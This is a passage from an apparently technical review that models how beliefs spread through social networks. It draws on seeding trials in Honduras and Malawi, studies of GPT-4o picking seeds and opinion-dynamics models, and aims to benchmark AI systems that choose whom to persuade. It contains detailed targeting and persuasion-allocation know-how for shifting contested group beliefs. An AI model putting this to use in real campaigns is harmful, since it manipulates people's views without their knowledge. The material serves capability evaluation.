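Ou, Buskens and colleagues (2022), in *Influence maximization under limited network information*, simulated this case on ten real networks of up to about 7,600 people. In their strategy, 15% of the network name one friend each, and the best-connected of those friends become the seeds. Even with twice as many seeds, random seeding mostly reached far less of the network, with gaps of as much as 50 to 80 percentage points in half the cases. Everyone in these simulations had the same threshold, which probably exaggerates the gap, because a cascade then tends either to spread across the network or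 to stall. Still, doubling the seeds is much more than "a few", so the kind of contagion a belief follows matters a great deal.

The comparison also depends on how long the spread runs. If the process on the star stops after one step, random seeds can convince the person at the centre but nobody beyond her. In simulations on Indian village networks, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match central seeding when the spread stopped after one or two rounds. After four rounds, it always needed fewer than 7 extra seeds. Good targeting therefore earns more credit in a short test than in a long one.

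### Advertising has a similar effect

The models so far assume that people hear of an idea only through their ties. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, dropped that assumption. In their simulation, a person's chance of adopting at each step is a constant α, for advertising and other outside influence, plus β times the share of her neighbours who have already adopted. They started each run from one seed, either a random person or the person who lies on the largest number of shortest paths between others, and measured how long the idea took to reach half the network.

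Without advertising, the central seed was more than twice as fast in an artificial network of 1,000 people with a few large hubs. The researchers then raised the strength of advertising, α, in small steps, on a scale where 100% is enough to saturate the network within 100 steps in half the runs. The central seed's advantage had already dropped sharply at 0.26% and had almost vanished above 3%. The same thing happened in two email networks and a Twitter network.

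Advertising works like a steady supply of extra random seeds. By a rough calculation, advertising at the 0.26% setting converts one person in the network of 1,000 every five or six steps, and each of those people starts a new spread.

Everyone in this model adopts eventually, so the result applies only to the speed of adoption, not its final reach. When Rossman and Fisher used several seeds, targeting gave a much smaller advantage to begin with, but outside influence reduced it less easily. Even so, targeting may add little if the group follows the news on the test topic or the system can post to everybody at once.

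### What this means for a benchmark

Where random and greedy seeds give nearly the same spread, it is hard to distinguish AI systems by the targets they choose. Suppose random seeds convince 50 people on average and greedy seeds 60, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs. If a system averages 55, halfway between the two, it takes about 64 runs each of the system and random seeding to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If greedy seeds convince only 54, a system halfway between averages 52, and the same comparison takes about 400 runs of each.

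The designer can find this out before the test, because both ends of the scale can be computed from the network model. Akbarpour and colleagues propose measuring how many extra seeds random seeding needs to come within a chosen percentage of a given strategy's result. They applied this measure to an earlier study of microfinance in Indian villages. Random seeding needed three extra seeds to come within 5% of the result from five central seeds, but only one extra to come within 5% of the result from ten.

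The same measure works for an AI system. The tester runs random seeding with the system's own number of seeds, then adds one seed at a time until the average spread matches the system's. In the seven-household building, the best pair (Elsa and Carla) gives 5.03 people in favour. Two random seeds average 4.33 and three average 5.27, so perfect targeting is worth less than one extra seed. In the eleven-person network from the previous section, the best pair gives 5.5, while four random seeds average 5.34 and five average 6.41, so perfect targeting is worth slightly more than two extra seeds. The difference comes mainly from the direction of the ties, because nobody in the eleven-person network can influence A, B or C, and a random seed therefore can't reach them through a friend.

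The measure is attractive because a campaign has to pay for contacts. Its weakness in small groups is that each extra seed counts as a convert. In the building, three random seeds are already three of the seven households. If only unvisited households count, the best pair wins over 3.03 of them and three random seeds win over 2.27. Adding more random seeds never closes that gap, because each one leaves fewer unvisited households to win over. In networks of 18 to 42 agents, the range in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, the tester should report the result both with and without the seeds counted.

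*When can overambitious seeding cost you* shows that seeding too many people can backfire in threshold models where people may abandon a product for good. Beliefs might behave similarly if people who accept a belief before any of their friends do then drop it and refuse to reconsider. The spread from random seeding could then peak below the AI system's result, and adding more seeds would never match it.

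### Picking networks that leave room for skill

The gap between random and well-chosen seeds is wider when there are few seeds, the run is short, there is no broadcast channel, ideas are hard to pass on but don't die out at once, or ties run one way from hubs to followers.

The shape of the network also affects which seeding strategy works best and by how much. In Ou and colleagues' simulations, strategies differed most on large online networks, where a few people have very many ties. On these networks, random friends of random people were better seeds than the best-connected people in a known 30% of the network. This fits Hsiao and Christakis's argument that hubs make poor targets when they cluster together. In small school networks, where people have more similar numbers of ties, the best-connected people were better seeds. In an artificial network with purely random ties, the strategies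 differed noticeably only when people needed 20% or 25% of their friends to adopt first. A designer who tests only one network and one threshold could easily miss the range where targeting matters.

With language-model agents, the topic matters too. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to share a post, given how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. Agents that followed many accounts responded similarly to all four posts tested, but the responses of agents that followed only a few varied considerably by post. In a sparse network, a small seed can start a cascade only if agents will often share a post after just one of their contacts has. The wording of a claim can therefore determine whether it spreads at all, and so whether good targeting can increase its spread.

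The test networks should include at least one where random seeding does well. If all of them reward targeting, a high score shows that a system can find good seeds, but it doesn't show that finding good seeds matters much in a typical town.

### Language models that choose the seeds

Zhao, Cheong and Pedrycz (2025), in *Bridging Visualization and Optimization*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of a network and asked it to name the best seeds. The networks ranged in size from 62 dolphins to 15,810 people linked by sexual contact. The researchers scored the seeds by simulating spread under both the independent cascade and linear threshold models.

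They used three or four differently worded prompts and ran each ten times, then kept the best seed set. A search program also tried swapping seeds for their neighbours and kept any swap that increased the spread. With this search, the seeds beat those from several centrality measures and from DeepIM, a neural network built for the task. Without the search, the seeds still beat those from most of the centrality measures on the large networks.

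It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the model. The listed comparisons don't include random seeds or greedy selection. Random seeds would also improve if someone kept the best of 30 or 40 attempts and then ran the same search. On the large networks, the picture labelled only people with many ties, so the researchers had already done part of the selection.

A companion study, *Visual Evolutionary Optimization on Combinatorial Problems with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhao and Cheong, 2025), shows how much such a filter can contribute. Zhao and Cheong used GPT-4o to propose starting seed sets for an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates by combining and altering them. They first cut each of eight networks down to at most 50 well-placed people so that the picture would be legible. They also chose seeds at random from both the full and reduced networks.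 The score estimates how many people the seeds would reach directly.

| Network | People | Random, full network | Random, reduced network | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAir (airports) | 332 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 49.9 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 236 | 407 | 411 |
| WikiVote | 7,066 | 316 | 545 | 564 |
| Texas84 | 36,365 | 543 | 2,595 | 2,630 |

GPT-4o had the highest average on all eight networks. On Texas84, however, the filter accounts for about 98% of its lead over ordinary random choice. GPT-4o was significantly better than random choice from the reduced network on five networks, but not significantly different from it on the other three, which include Facebook and Texas84. On USAir, even ordinary random choice came within about 2% of GPT-4o's average, so that network is of little use for telling a good selector from a bad one. GPT-4o is now an old model, and these results are a poor guide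 to what current systems can do.

The results for the coding agent that Alagharu and colleagues describe also depend heavily on which method it is compared with. On Digg, with 5% of people chosen as seeds, the agent beat IMM by almost ten percentage points, but it beat an adaptive version of a much simpler rule by only 2.3 points. That rule picks well-connected people and marks down anyone whose friends are already seeds. On the smaller network of scientists, with the same share of seeds, all the methods fell within 2.2 points of one another, which made them hard to tell apart.

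## Checking the model against field trials of seeding

In the simulations so far, the researchers wrote the rule for how ideas spread. Field trials measure how ideas spread among real people, so they can show whether carefully chosen seeds work better than random ones outside the model. Researchers usually assign whole villages at random to different seeding strategies, give the seeds in every village the same product or training, and then record what everyone else does.

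### Two trials in Honduras

*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) reports such a trial in 32 villages in rural Honduras, with 5,773 participants. The trial introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying drinking water. For each product, the seeds were randomly chosen people in nine villages, the people most often named as contacts in another nine, and random friends of random people in a further nine. Seeds made up 5% of each village. Each seed received the product and four tickets to give to people in other households, who could exchange a ticket for the same product at a local shop. Anyone who did so received four more tickets to hand on.

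Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the vitamin tickets where the seeds were random friends, 66.2% where they were random people, and 61.0% where they were the best-connected people. Redemption was 8.1 percentage points higher with random friends than with random people, a relative increase of 12.2% (95% interval 6.9 to 17.9%). For chlorine, villagers redeemed about 55% of the tickets under all three strategies.

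The interval for vitamins is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 2,700 tickets were independent, when the trial had only nine villages per strategy. If redemption varied between villages with a standard deviation of 10 points for local reasons, the difference between two averages of nine villages would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, and a gap of 8.1 could easily be chance. The researchers grouped similar villages before assigning them, which reduces this problem. They also ran an analysis that allowed for differences between villages. It found that people redeemed the seeds' own tickets at 1.65 times the rate when the seeds were random friends (interval 1.10 to 2.47). For tickets that came from someone the seeds had reached, the ratio was only 1.15, which could easily be chance. The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence of an advantage one step from the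 seeds, but not two steps away.

The tickets also make this a weak test of seeding the best-connected people. Under independent cascades, these people do well as seeds because each extra friend is another chance to convince someone. In the villages, the best-connected seeds were named by 2.2 times as many people as random seeds were, but they had the same four tickets as everyone else.

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. The trial compared choosing random households with choosing the households of random friends. The researchers call the second strategy friendship nomination, although nobody has to judge who is influential. They also varied the share of households chosen (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100%), with eleven villages for each combination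 of share and strategy. Health workers visited the chosen households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and the care of young children. The researchers surveyed both visited and unvisited villagers on 117 outcomes, before the programme and again about two years later.

They then estimated how many households each strategy had to include to get about the same result as including every household. Targeting random friends required discernibly fewer households on 34 of the 117 outcomes, by an average of 7.4 percentage points (interval 5.1 to 9.7). This average overstates the strategy's typical advantage because it covers only those 34 outcomes. When the researchers counted households as treated only if they had received at least 15 of the 22 visits, targeting friends did better on 93 outcomes, by an average of 2.9 points. Among households the programme hadn't chosen, the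 advantage was 1.5 points (0.9 to 2.0) across 113 outcomes.

In a village of 100 households, then, a programme that chooses friends needs to target between one and seven fewer households. The advantage was larger when the programme chose only 5 or 10% of households, which is closer to a campaign with few seeds. Even so, these results fit the argument of Akbarpour and colleagues that a few extra random seeds can often replace good targeting.

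Noisy data weaken the measure by making it easier for a partial programme to look the same as a full one. An outcome also can't distinguish the strategies when nearly everyone already agrees. For example, in villages where the programme included everyone, 98.7% agreed that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child. With 32% of households included, 98.7% agreed under random choice and 98.4% under friendship nomination.

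The trial is stronger evidence that relayed effects exist. Knowledge spread more readily than practices, but 11 of the 44 outcomes about practices showed an effect on the immediate neighbours of treated households, and 10 on households further away.

### When one friend is not enough

The choice of seeds mattered for vitamins but not for chlorine, perhaps because people needed more persuading to use chlorine. Villagers regarded vitamins as beneficial and easy to take, but they knew chlorine mainly as a laundry product, and purifying water with it takes several steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may need encouragement from several others before they make a change like that. Chlorine use would then be a complex contagion, whereas in *simple contagion* one contact can be enough.

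Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2018), in *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, show how a need for several contacts can arise from ordinary caution. A farmer hears of a new technique and thinks it equally likely to pay off or not. Each informed neighbour can give her an opinion, which is right with probability α. If she asks λ neighbours and all of them favour the technique, her confidence that it pays off rises to

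α^λ / (α^λ + (1 − α)^λ).

Asking around takes effort, so she does it only if unanimous approval could make her confident enough to adopt. If success would bring in 1.3 times what the technique costs her, she needs to be about 77% confident that it will work. One neighbour is enough if neighbours' opinions are more than 77% accurate. She needs two if their accuracy is between 65% and 77%, and at least three if it is lower. By this reasoning, people should need to hear from more friends to accept a claim those friends can't easily check than to accept news of a job vacancy.

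The seven-household building shows how this affects the choice of seeds. Anna talks to Bert, Carla and Dirk, Bert and Carla talk to each other, Dirk talks to Elsa, and Elsa talks to Frank and Greta. The table compares two rules: the earlier one, where agreement passes along each tie with probability 0.5, and one where a household agrees only after two of its neighbours have.

| Seeds | In favour if each tie has a one-in-two chance | In favour if two neighbours must agree first |
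|---|---|---|
| Elsa and Carla | 5.03 | 2 |
| Anna and Elsa | 5 | 3 |
| Bert and Dirk | 4.5 | 4 |
| Anna and Bert | 3.75 | 3 |

Elsa and Carla were the best pair under simple contagion because they covered different parts of the building. Under complex contagion they convince nobody, because they have no neighbour in common. Bert and Dirk now tie with Carla and Dirk as the best pair. Bert and Dirk both talk to Anna, so she agrees, and then Anna and Bert together convince Carla. Seeds now need to share contacts, an overlap that a planner tries to avoid under simple contagion.

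Returns no longer diminish, so the greedy algorithm loses its guarantee, as with the fixed thresholds described earlier. Bert adds only himself to an empty seed set, but he adds three households once Dirk is a seed. In the first round every household adds exactly one, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. If it picks Anna, no second seed can bring the total above three.

### Choosing farmers in Malawi

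Beaman and colleagues tested the two kinds of contagion directly in 200 villages in Malawi. The Ministry of Agriculture trained two farmers in each village in pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Hardly anyone in the area used the method. The researchers mapped who talked to whom about farming, then simulated the spread from every possible pair of seeds 2,000 times. This is influence maximisation on a scale small enough to check every pair, so greedy selection is unnecessary.

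The trial assigned each village at random to one of four ways of choosing its pair of seeds. The first chose the pair that would work best if most people needed only one informed contact, and the second chose the pair that would work best if most needed two. The third was the same as the second, except that researchers guessed who knew whom from how close together people's plots were. In the remaining villages, the government's extension workers picked the seeds as they normally would, using what they knew of the farmers. No village had randomly chosen seeds.

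The next table gives the share of villages where the survey found at least one adopter besides the seeds in the second season, along with the shares that the simulations predicted.

| How the seeds were chosen | Predicted if one contact is enough | Predicted if two are needed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair for complex contagion | 94% | 70% | 67% |
| Best pair for simple contagion | 94% | Under 50% | 57% |
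| Complex contagion, using plot locations | 85% | Under 50% | 52% |
| Extension workers' choice | 85% | Under 50% | 42% |

The complex-contagion seeds clearly did better than the extension workers' choice, but the 10-point lead over the simple-contagion seeds could be due to chance (p = 0.30). In the third season, with data from 141 villages, the observed shares were 85% for the complex-contagion seeds, 73% for the simple-contagion seeds, 73% for the seeds based on plot locations, and 54% for the extension workers' choice.

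The share of farmers who adopted gives less support to complex contagion. In the second season it was 3.8% in villages where extension workers chose the seeds, and 3.6 percentage points higher with either set of seeds from the network model. By the third season it was 7.5% in the extension workers' villages, and the results of the four methods were no longer detectably different. The trial is therefore good evidence that seeds from a network model can beat experienced local judgement, but weaker evidence about which model to use.

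The observed figures look more like the predictions for complex contagion. But the simulations predict who becomes informed about the pits, while the survey counted who adopted them. Many informed farmers may have decided against digging pits, which would make spread look slow even if one contact were enough to inform a farmer. The complex-contagion seeds were also the most central on every measure the researchers computed, so their advantage may not be due to shared contacts alone.

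The researchers also compared individual farmers who knew the trained seeds with farmers in other villages who knew the people the model would have picked there. This controls for the effect of knowing a central farmer, which might matter even if nobody had trained her. After a year, people who knew both trained seeds were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than people who knew neither, and also significantly more likely than people who knew one. In the second year, they were 3.9 points more likely to have adopted it than people who knew neither. The increase for people who knew one seed was 1.2 points, though the difference between those two figures could be chance (p = 0.17).

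In the published article of the same name, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) conclude that their results are consistent with many farmers needing to learn from several people, and that the spread can stall without proper targeting.

Mapping 200 villages is expensive, so Beaman and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to find good pairs. In their simulations of complex contagion, an extension worker interviews a few random farmers, picks the one with the most contacts, and trains that farmer's two best-connected friends. These pairs produced 84–90% as much adoption as the best pair. The method works because the two friends share at least one well-connected contact. A benchmark could add this rule to its comparisons. Beaman and colleagues also cite Banerjee and colleagues, who asked villagers whom to tell if they wanted news of a loan product to reach everyone. The people named were central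 in the network and improved the spread.

Evidence from Uganda also seems to favour close-knit seeds, but it is weak evidence about contagion. Chami, Kontoleon and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion of treatment in social networks and mass drug administration*, followed volunteers who handed out deworming drugs in 17 villages. Volunteers whose friends were also friends with one another reached more households. The tenth with the most close-knit friends reached an estimated 78%, against 69% for the tenth with the least, while centrality made no detectable difference. But the volunteers had to visit each household themselves, so the result mostly describes how they did their rounds. In 85% of the households they missed, nobody eligible for the drugs knew the drugs were available. The study was also observational, and the villages had chosen the volunteers.

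### Long ties and occasional early adopters

A long tie connects people in distant parts of a network. If everyone strictly needs two contacts to adopt an idea before they do, a single long tie can't spread it, because the person at the far end hears from only one adopter. Seeds should then be placed close together, and the idea can spread only where several ties connect the same parts of the network.

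The objection is that real people sometimes adopt with only one contact. Suppose someone with one adopting friend has a 2% chance of adopting each week. With 30 long ties, the chance that at least one carries the idea across in a given week is 45%. If the new adopter has ten friends nearby, each with the same 2% chance, the chance that at least one of them adopts the following week is 18%. People who know both adopters then have the two contacts they need. A few long ties can therefore speed up a contagion that depends mostly on reinforcement, and a model with strict thresholds will undervalue seeds that are far apart.

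Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, found that when people need reinforcement from several contacts before they adopt, many routes through a network work in only one direction, even if every tie runs both ways. In the building, for example, Bert and Dirk can win over Anna and Carla, but if Anna and Carla are the seeds, they win over Bert and never Dirk, who hears only from Anna. In Tschofenig and Guilbeault's simulations, the more reinforcement people needed, the more the contagion flowed from the edge of the network towards its best-connected people. The pattern remained when some people adopted without the required number of contacts. A directed AI system that starts with obscure people may therefore have chosen well, even though those people would score poorly in a ranking by number of ties.

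A tester can measure how much reinforcement people need. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) uses a country-scale marketing experiment designed for this purpose. The experiment randomly exposed people to one or two friends whom the company had encouraged to share a coupon for a mobile data product. Simple contagion also predicts that two friends will work better than one. If one friend convinces 10% of people, two friends acting independently should convince 19%, so only a figure clearly above 19% would indicate that the friends reinforce each other.

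The same calculation shows why the individual results from Malawi are only suggestive. Knowing one trained seed raised adoption by 1.2 points, so two seeds acting independently would raise it by about 2.4. The observed increase of 3.9 points is higher, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out simple contagion. Researchers testing beliefs could run a small version of the coupon design before choosing their reference seeds, with some people hearing the claim from one friend and others from two.

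### Why popular seeds can disappoint

Hsiao and Christakis argue that hubs make poor targets when ties concentrate around them, an effect they call the influence "paradox". They expect it to be strongest for behaviours that need reinforcement.

Their clearest evidence is a simulation of 100 people who have seven ties on average. The best-connected tenth are the seeds, and everyone else adopts once 15% of their contacts have. Everyone ends up adopting when ties are random, but only slightly more than half do when the same number of ties is concentrated on a few hubs. Adoption differs much less between the two networks when the seeds are chosen at random.

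More concentration helps popular seeds when the threshold is below about 12% and hurts them when it is above. The researchers fitted a line to the gap in adoption between popular and random seeds, and its slope changes sign at that threshold. For someone with seven ties, one friend is 14% of their contacts, so the change comes close to the point where one friend is no longer enough to make them adopt. At thresholds of 30% and above, nothing spread from popular seeds.

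They describe spread from hubs in a concentrated network as wide but shallow, because the hubs' followers have no second adopter nearby. In the less concentrated networks, well-connected people are more often connected to one another, so adoption can build up among them before it spreads outwards.

The field evidence for the paradox is much weaker. Hsiao and Christakis reanalysed the vitamin and chlorine trial, comparing the villages where the best-connected people had been seeds, nine villages for each product. They report that chlorine uptake was lower in villages with more concentrated ties, while vitamin uptake was flat or slightly higher. They treat chlorine as the product that needs more reinforcement, partly because fewer people took it up, but lower uptake could also mean that people liked it less.

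The result may also run in the opposite direction from the claim. The researchers measured concentration by fitting a formula in which the share of people with x ties is proportional to x^(−α), and they read a larger α as more concentration. But a larger α makes people with very many ties rarer. If the village values are the fitted exponents, chlorine did worse where ties were less concentrated. The simulations do not have this problem, because the researchers set the concentration in them directly.

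### From vitamins to contested beliefs

These trials mostly measured what people knew or did. Of the 117 outcomes in the larger Honduras trial, 68 were about knowledge, 44 about practices and only five about attitudes. After allowing for missed visits, choosing random friends reduced the share of households needed on those five by an average of 1.9 points, with an interval that almost reaches zero (0.07 to 3.73). Airoldi and Christakis list other seeding trials on microfinance, vitamins, iron-fortified salt, farming methods, after-school tutoring and bullying in American schools. Bullying is perhaps the closest to a contested social norm, and none of the trials is about a disputed political or factual claim.

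Practices can also spread without a matching change in belief. In the vitamin and chlorine trial, better seeding got vitamins to more people, but those who redeemed tickets were about equally convinced that the products worked, however the seeds were chosen.

Health workers and a government ministry also promoted these practices openly, with no organised campaign against them. In Malawi, trained farmers harvested 13% more maize than the comparable farmers whom the model would have picked elsewhere, and their neighbours could see the crop. Someone who hears a disputed claim about a bypass cannot check it by looking at a crop, and may have other friends who argue the opposite. Both differences could raise the number of supportive contacts a person needs, although these trials do not measure by how much.

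Real seeds also often fail to adopt, which the basic model does not allow for. The ministry trained 93% of its assigned farmers or their spouses, but only about 31% of trained farmers used pit planting in the first year. A directed AI system trying to shift a contested belief has to persuade its own seeds, and it will probably fail with many. This reduces the gain from choosing seeds well, because a well-placed person who remains unconvinced passes nothing on.

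The Malawi design is easier to carry over than any of the effect sizes. A test can compute one reference set for simple contagion and another for complex contagion, assign comparable groups to each at random, and use the better result as the standard for the AI system. It should add random seeds, which the Malawi trial lacked. It also needs enough groups, because the Malawi trial, with about 50 villages for each method, was too small to show whether a 10-point difference between two sets of well-chosen seeds was real.

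## Defining and modelling a shift in group belief

The cascade models suit a purchase such as a heat pump, because a household either has one or doesn't, and few people take one out a month later. But belief comes in degrees and can reverse. The models also put everyone who hasn't adopted into one category, whether undecided or firmly opposed, so a campaign that brought fifty firm opponents round to neutrality would score zero.

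In one of Nasim and Fay's simulations, belief shifted and then moved back. A language model argued that genetically modified foods pose distinctive health risks, and its lead over the no-campaign run peaked near the fourth round, then returned to zero after the messages stopped. A cascade model, in which agents stay converted, would have made the early lead look permanent.

Persuasion can also backfire. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) gave language-model agents opinions on a seven-point scale and had them debate in pairs. An agent moved one point closer to its opponent's view if it accepted the opponent's argument and one point further away if it rejected it.

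Models of graded belief give each person a number, from 0 (fully opposed) to 1 (fully in favour), and a rule for updating it. *Opinion maximisation* is the problem of choosing whom to persuade so that the group's average ends as high as possible, and the best choice depends on the updating rule.

### Averaging with everyone you listen to

In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces her view with a weighted average of her own view and those of her contacts. If x_i(t) is person i's view in round t, and w_ij is the weight she gives to person j, then

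x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t),

where each person's weights add up to 1.

Hugo, Ines and Jonas share an office. Ines talks to both men, but the two men don't talk to each other. The rows of the matrix W show how much weight each person gives to whom.

| | Hugo's view | Ines's view | Jonas's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ines | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Jonas | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three end up agreeing on a weighted average of their starting views, with weight 0.25 on Hugo's, 0.5 on Ines's and 0.25 on Jonas's. Applying the same weights to their views after each round of averaging gives the same result. For example, Hugo's old view has weight 0.5 in his own new view and 0.25 in Ines's, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, as before. Since the differences between the three shrink to nothing, the view they come to share must equal this weighted average.

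The *influence weights* are therefore 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If a persuader raises Ines's opening view by 0.4, the consensus rises by 0.2. The same change in Hugo or Jonas raises it by 0.1. Ines has twice as many ties as Hugo or Jonas and twice the influence. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) reports the same pattern in its model, where each person's opening view counts in proportion to their degree, or number of ties. The pattern can fail when people weigh their contacts unequally. Someone with few ties can be the best target if influential people listen closely to her.

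### Holding on to an opening view

Few real groups discuss a contested question until everyone agrees. The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for lasting disagreement by keeping each person partly anchored to her opening view:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) x_i(0).

Here λ_i is person i's *susceptibility*. If λ_i is 1, she behaves as in the DeGroot model, and if it is 0, she never changes her belief. This model also has better evidence than competing models. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a 2017 assessment by Friedkin and Bullo that no other such model had been tested in a sustained series of experiments on people.

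Suppose everyone in the office has a susceptibility of 0.5. If the persuader raises Ines's opening view by 0.4, she ends 0.3 higher than she otherwise would and Hugo and Jonas each end 0.1 higher, so the mean rises by 0.167. If the persuader raises Hugo's instead, he ends 0.283 higher, Ines 0.05 and Jonas 0.017, and the mean rises by 0.117. Ines is still the best target, but her advantage over Hugo has halved, from 0.1 to 0.05. If nobody listened to anyone else, the mean would rise by 0.133 whoever the persuader chose. In a firmly anchored group, a test is therefore unlikely to detect good targeting, and the result mostly reflects how persuasive the messages are.

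The best target also depends on how far each person can still move. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions*, consider a persuader who can change k people's opening views to 1. The gain from changing a person's view is her influence weight multiplied by the gap between her opening view and 1. If Ines starts at 0.8 and the men at 0.2, moving Ines to 1 raises the mean by 0.083, while moving either man to 1 raises it by 0.233.

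With this kind of persuasion, each person's opening view adds a fixed amount to the final mean, whoever else the persuader has converted. The best set is therefore the k people with the highest values, and the planner doesn't need the greedy algorithm or its 63% guarantee. Choosing two targets with the same friends is not wasteful here, although it was under independent cascades.

Susceptibility can also change the ranking. Wang and colleagues calculate influence weights by tracing where people's views come from. Each search starts with a person chosen at random. At person i, it stops with probability 1 − λ_i, meaning that her view comes from her own anchor. Otherwise, it moves to someone she listens to and the step repeats. A person's influence weight is the share of searches that stop at her, so stubborn people get more weight. If Hugo's susceptibility falls to 0.1 while the others stay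 at 0.5, raising his opening view by 0.4 lifts the mean by 0.158, compared with 0.132 for Ines. Hugo becomes the best target, provided the persuader can move him. The model takes the 0.4 shift as given, but people who ignore their colleagues may well ignore a persuader too.

A planner also has to know everyone's initial opinion, which the test can only estimate. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and Pitoura, 2026) drops the usual assumption that these opinions are known exactly and chooses the plan that does best in the worst case. On several real networks, noisy estimates did considerably less damage to its plans than to those from standard methods.

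Hostile ties are a harder complication. *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (2024) models some people as moving away from the views of those they distrust. A person's influence weight can then be negative, so winning them over lowers the group's average belief. Counting ties would not reveal this, nor would a reference calculated as if all ties were friendly.

### Spreading the effort

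Economists have studied a similar targeting problem for actions. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, model people who each choose how much of something to do, such as how much effort to invest. Person i's choice is

a_i = b_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j,

where b_i is her own incentive, g_ij is the strength of her tie to j, and β describes how others' actions affect her. The final views in the Friedkin–Johnsen model satisfy an equation of the same form, with the anchor in place of the incentive.

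If β is positive, people do more when their neighbours do more. A planner with a large budget should then raise incentives roughly in proportion to *eigenvector centrality*, a score that is high for people whose contacts also score highly. With three people in a line and equal ties, the middle person's incentive should rise about 1.4 times as much as each end person's. If β is negative, people do less when their neighbours do more, as when a resident doesn't write to the council because her neighbour already has. The best plan then raises some people's incentives and lowers their neighbours', for example by encouraging the two end people in the line and discouraging the middle one.

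These targets don't carry over directly to a test of belief, because Galeotti and colleagues maximise the group's total welfare, which in their main examples depends on the squares of people's actions, while the test measures how far beliefs move towards a stated position. Their assumption about costs is more useful. They assume that the cost of changing one person's incentive rises with the square of the change, so a small first change costs little and each further change of the same size costs more.

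Persuasion may work the same way. If it does, moving Ines by 0.4 takes 0.16 units of effort (0.4²) and, with susceptibility 0.5, raises the office's mean by 0.167. With almost the same effort, the persuader could move Ines by 0.28 and each man by 0.2, which raises the mean by 0.233. The best plan therefore depends on whether the test limits the number of people contacted, which favours choosing a few good targets, or total effort, which can favour talking to everyone.

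### Persuaders who keep talking

So far the persuader has acted once, before the discussion began. An AI system can keep sending messages, which modellers represent with a *stubborn agent* that influences others but never changes its own view.

Under DeGroot averaging, a single stubborn agent eventually brings everyone to its own opinion. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, proved this under weaker conditions than earlier work had required. Suppose everyone in the office starts with an opinion of 0 and the persuader keeps Ines at 1. After three rounds, the mean opinion is 0.92. If the persuader keeps Hugo at 1 instead, it is 0.57. Both means approach 1, so the choice of target affects only the speed, and a long enough test couldn't distinguish good targeting from bad.

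When a group includes stubborn opponents, the choice of whom to persuade permanently affects the group's mean belief. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) studies where to place one stubborn supporter in such a group. If Hugo always stays at 0 and the persuader holds Ines at 1, Jonas eventually joins her and the mean is 0.67. If the persuader holds Jonas at 1 instead, Ines settles halfway between him and Hugo, and the mean is 0.5. Ines is the better target because Hugo can influence Jonas only through her. In these models, only the stubborn members' opening views affect the final result. *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (2020) notes the same for the voter model, where people copy the yes-or-no view of a random neighbour.

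Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, applied this approach to Twitter users discussing Brexit and the French *gilets jaunes* protests. They treated users with extreme opinions as stubborn, then calculated where opinions would settle if a new stubborn account gained selected users as followers. Adding targets has diminishing returns in this problem, so the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee holds for the average opinion. Greedy selection also did better than choosing people by follower count, by how often they post, or by how much the average would move if they became stubborn supporters. Nobody ran the campaign, so the results compare targeting methods within the model and are not evidence of how far real users' opinions would move.

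### Ignoring distant views

In *bounded-confidence* models, people listen only to views close to their own. In the Hegselmann–Krause version,

x_i(t+1) = the average of x_j(t) over everyone with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε,

where the average includes person i herself and ε is how far from her own view she will listen. In a network, it covers only her contacts.

In *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, Zheng and Porter (2026) use a related version in which people meet in random pairs. When ε is large, everyone ends up in one camp. As it shrinks, the group splits into two camps (polarisation), then three or more (fragmentation). They added two equally strong, exactly opposite media sources and found that a large cluster of people could still move steadily towards one of them. The setup favours neither side, so chance differences in starting views and in who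 meets whom must decide the direction. One campaign run and one no-campaign run could easily differ this much by chance, so the test needs many of each.

It is less obvious here whom to target. Suppose Hugo starts at 0.3, Ines at 0.6 and Jonas at 1.0, and each takes an equally weighted average of the views of the people they talk to, counting only views within 0.35 of their own. Ines listens to Hugo but not to Jonas, whose view is 0.4 from hers. The table shows what happens if the persuader changes one person's opening view by 0.1.

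| Change before discussion | Final views (Hugo, Ines, Jonas) | Mean | Number above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45, 0.45, 1.0 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Hugo up to 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.67 | 1 |
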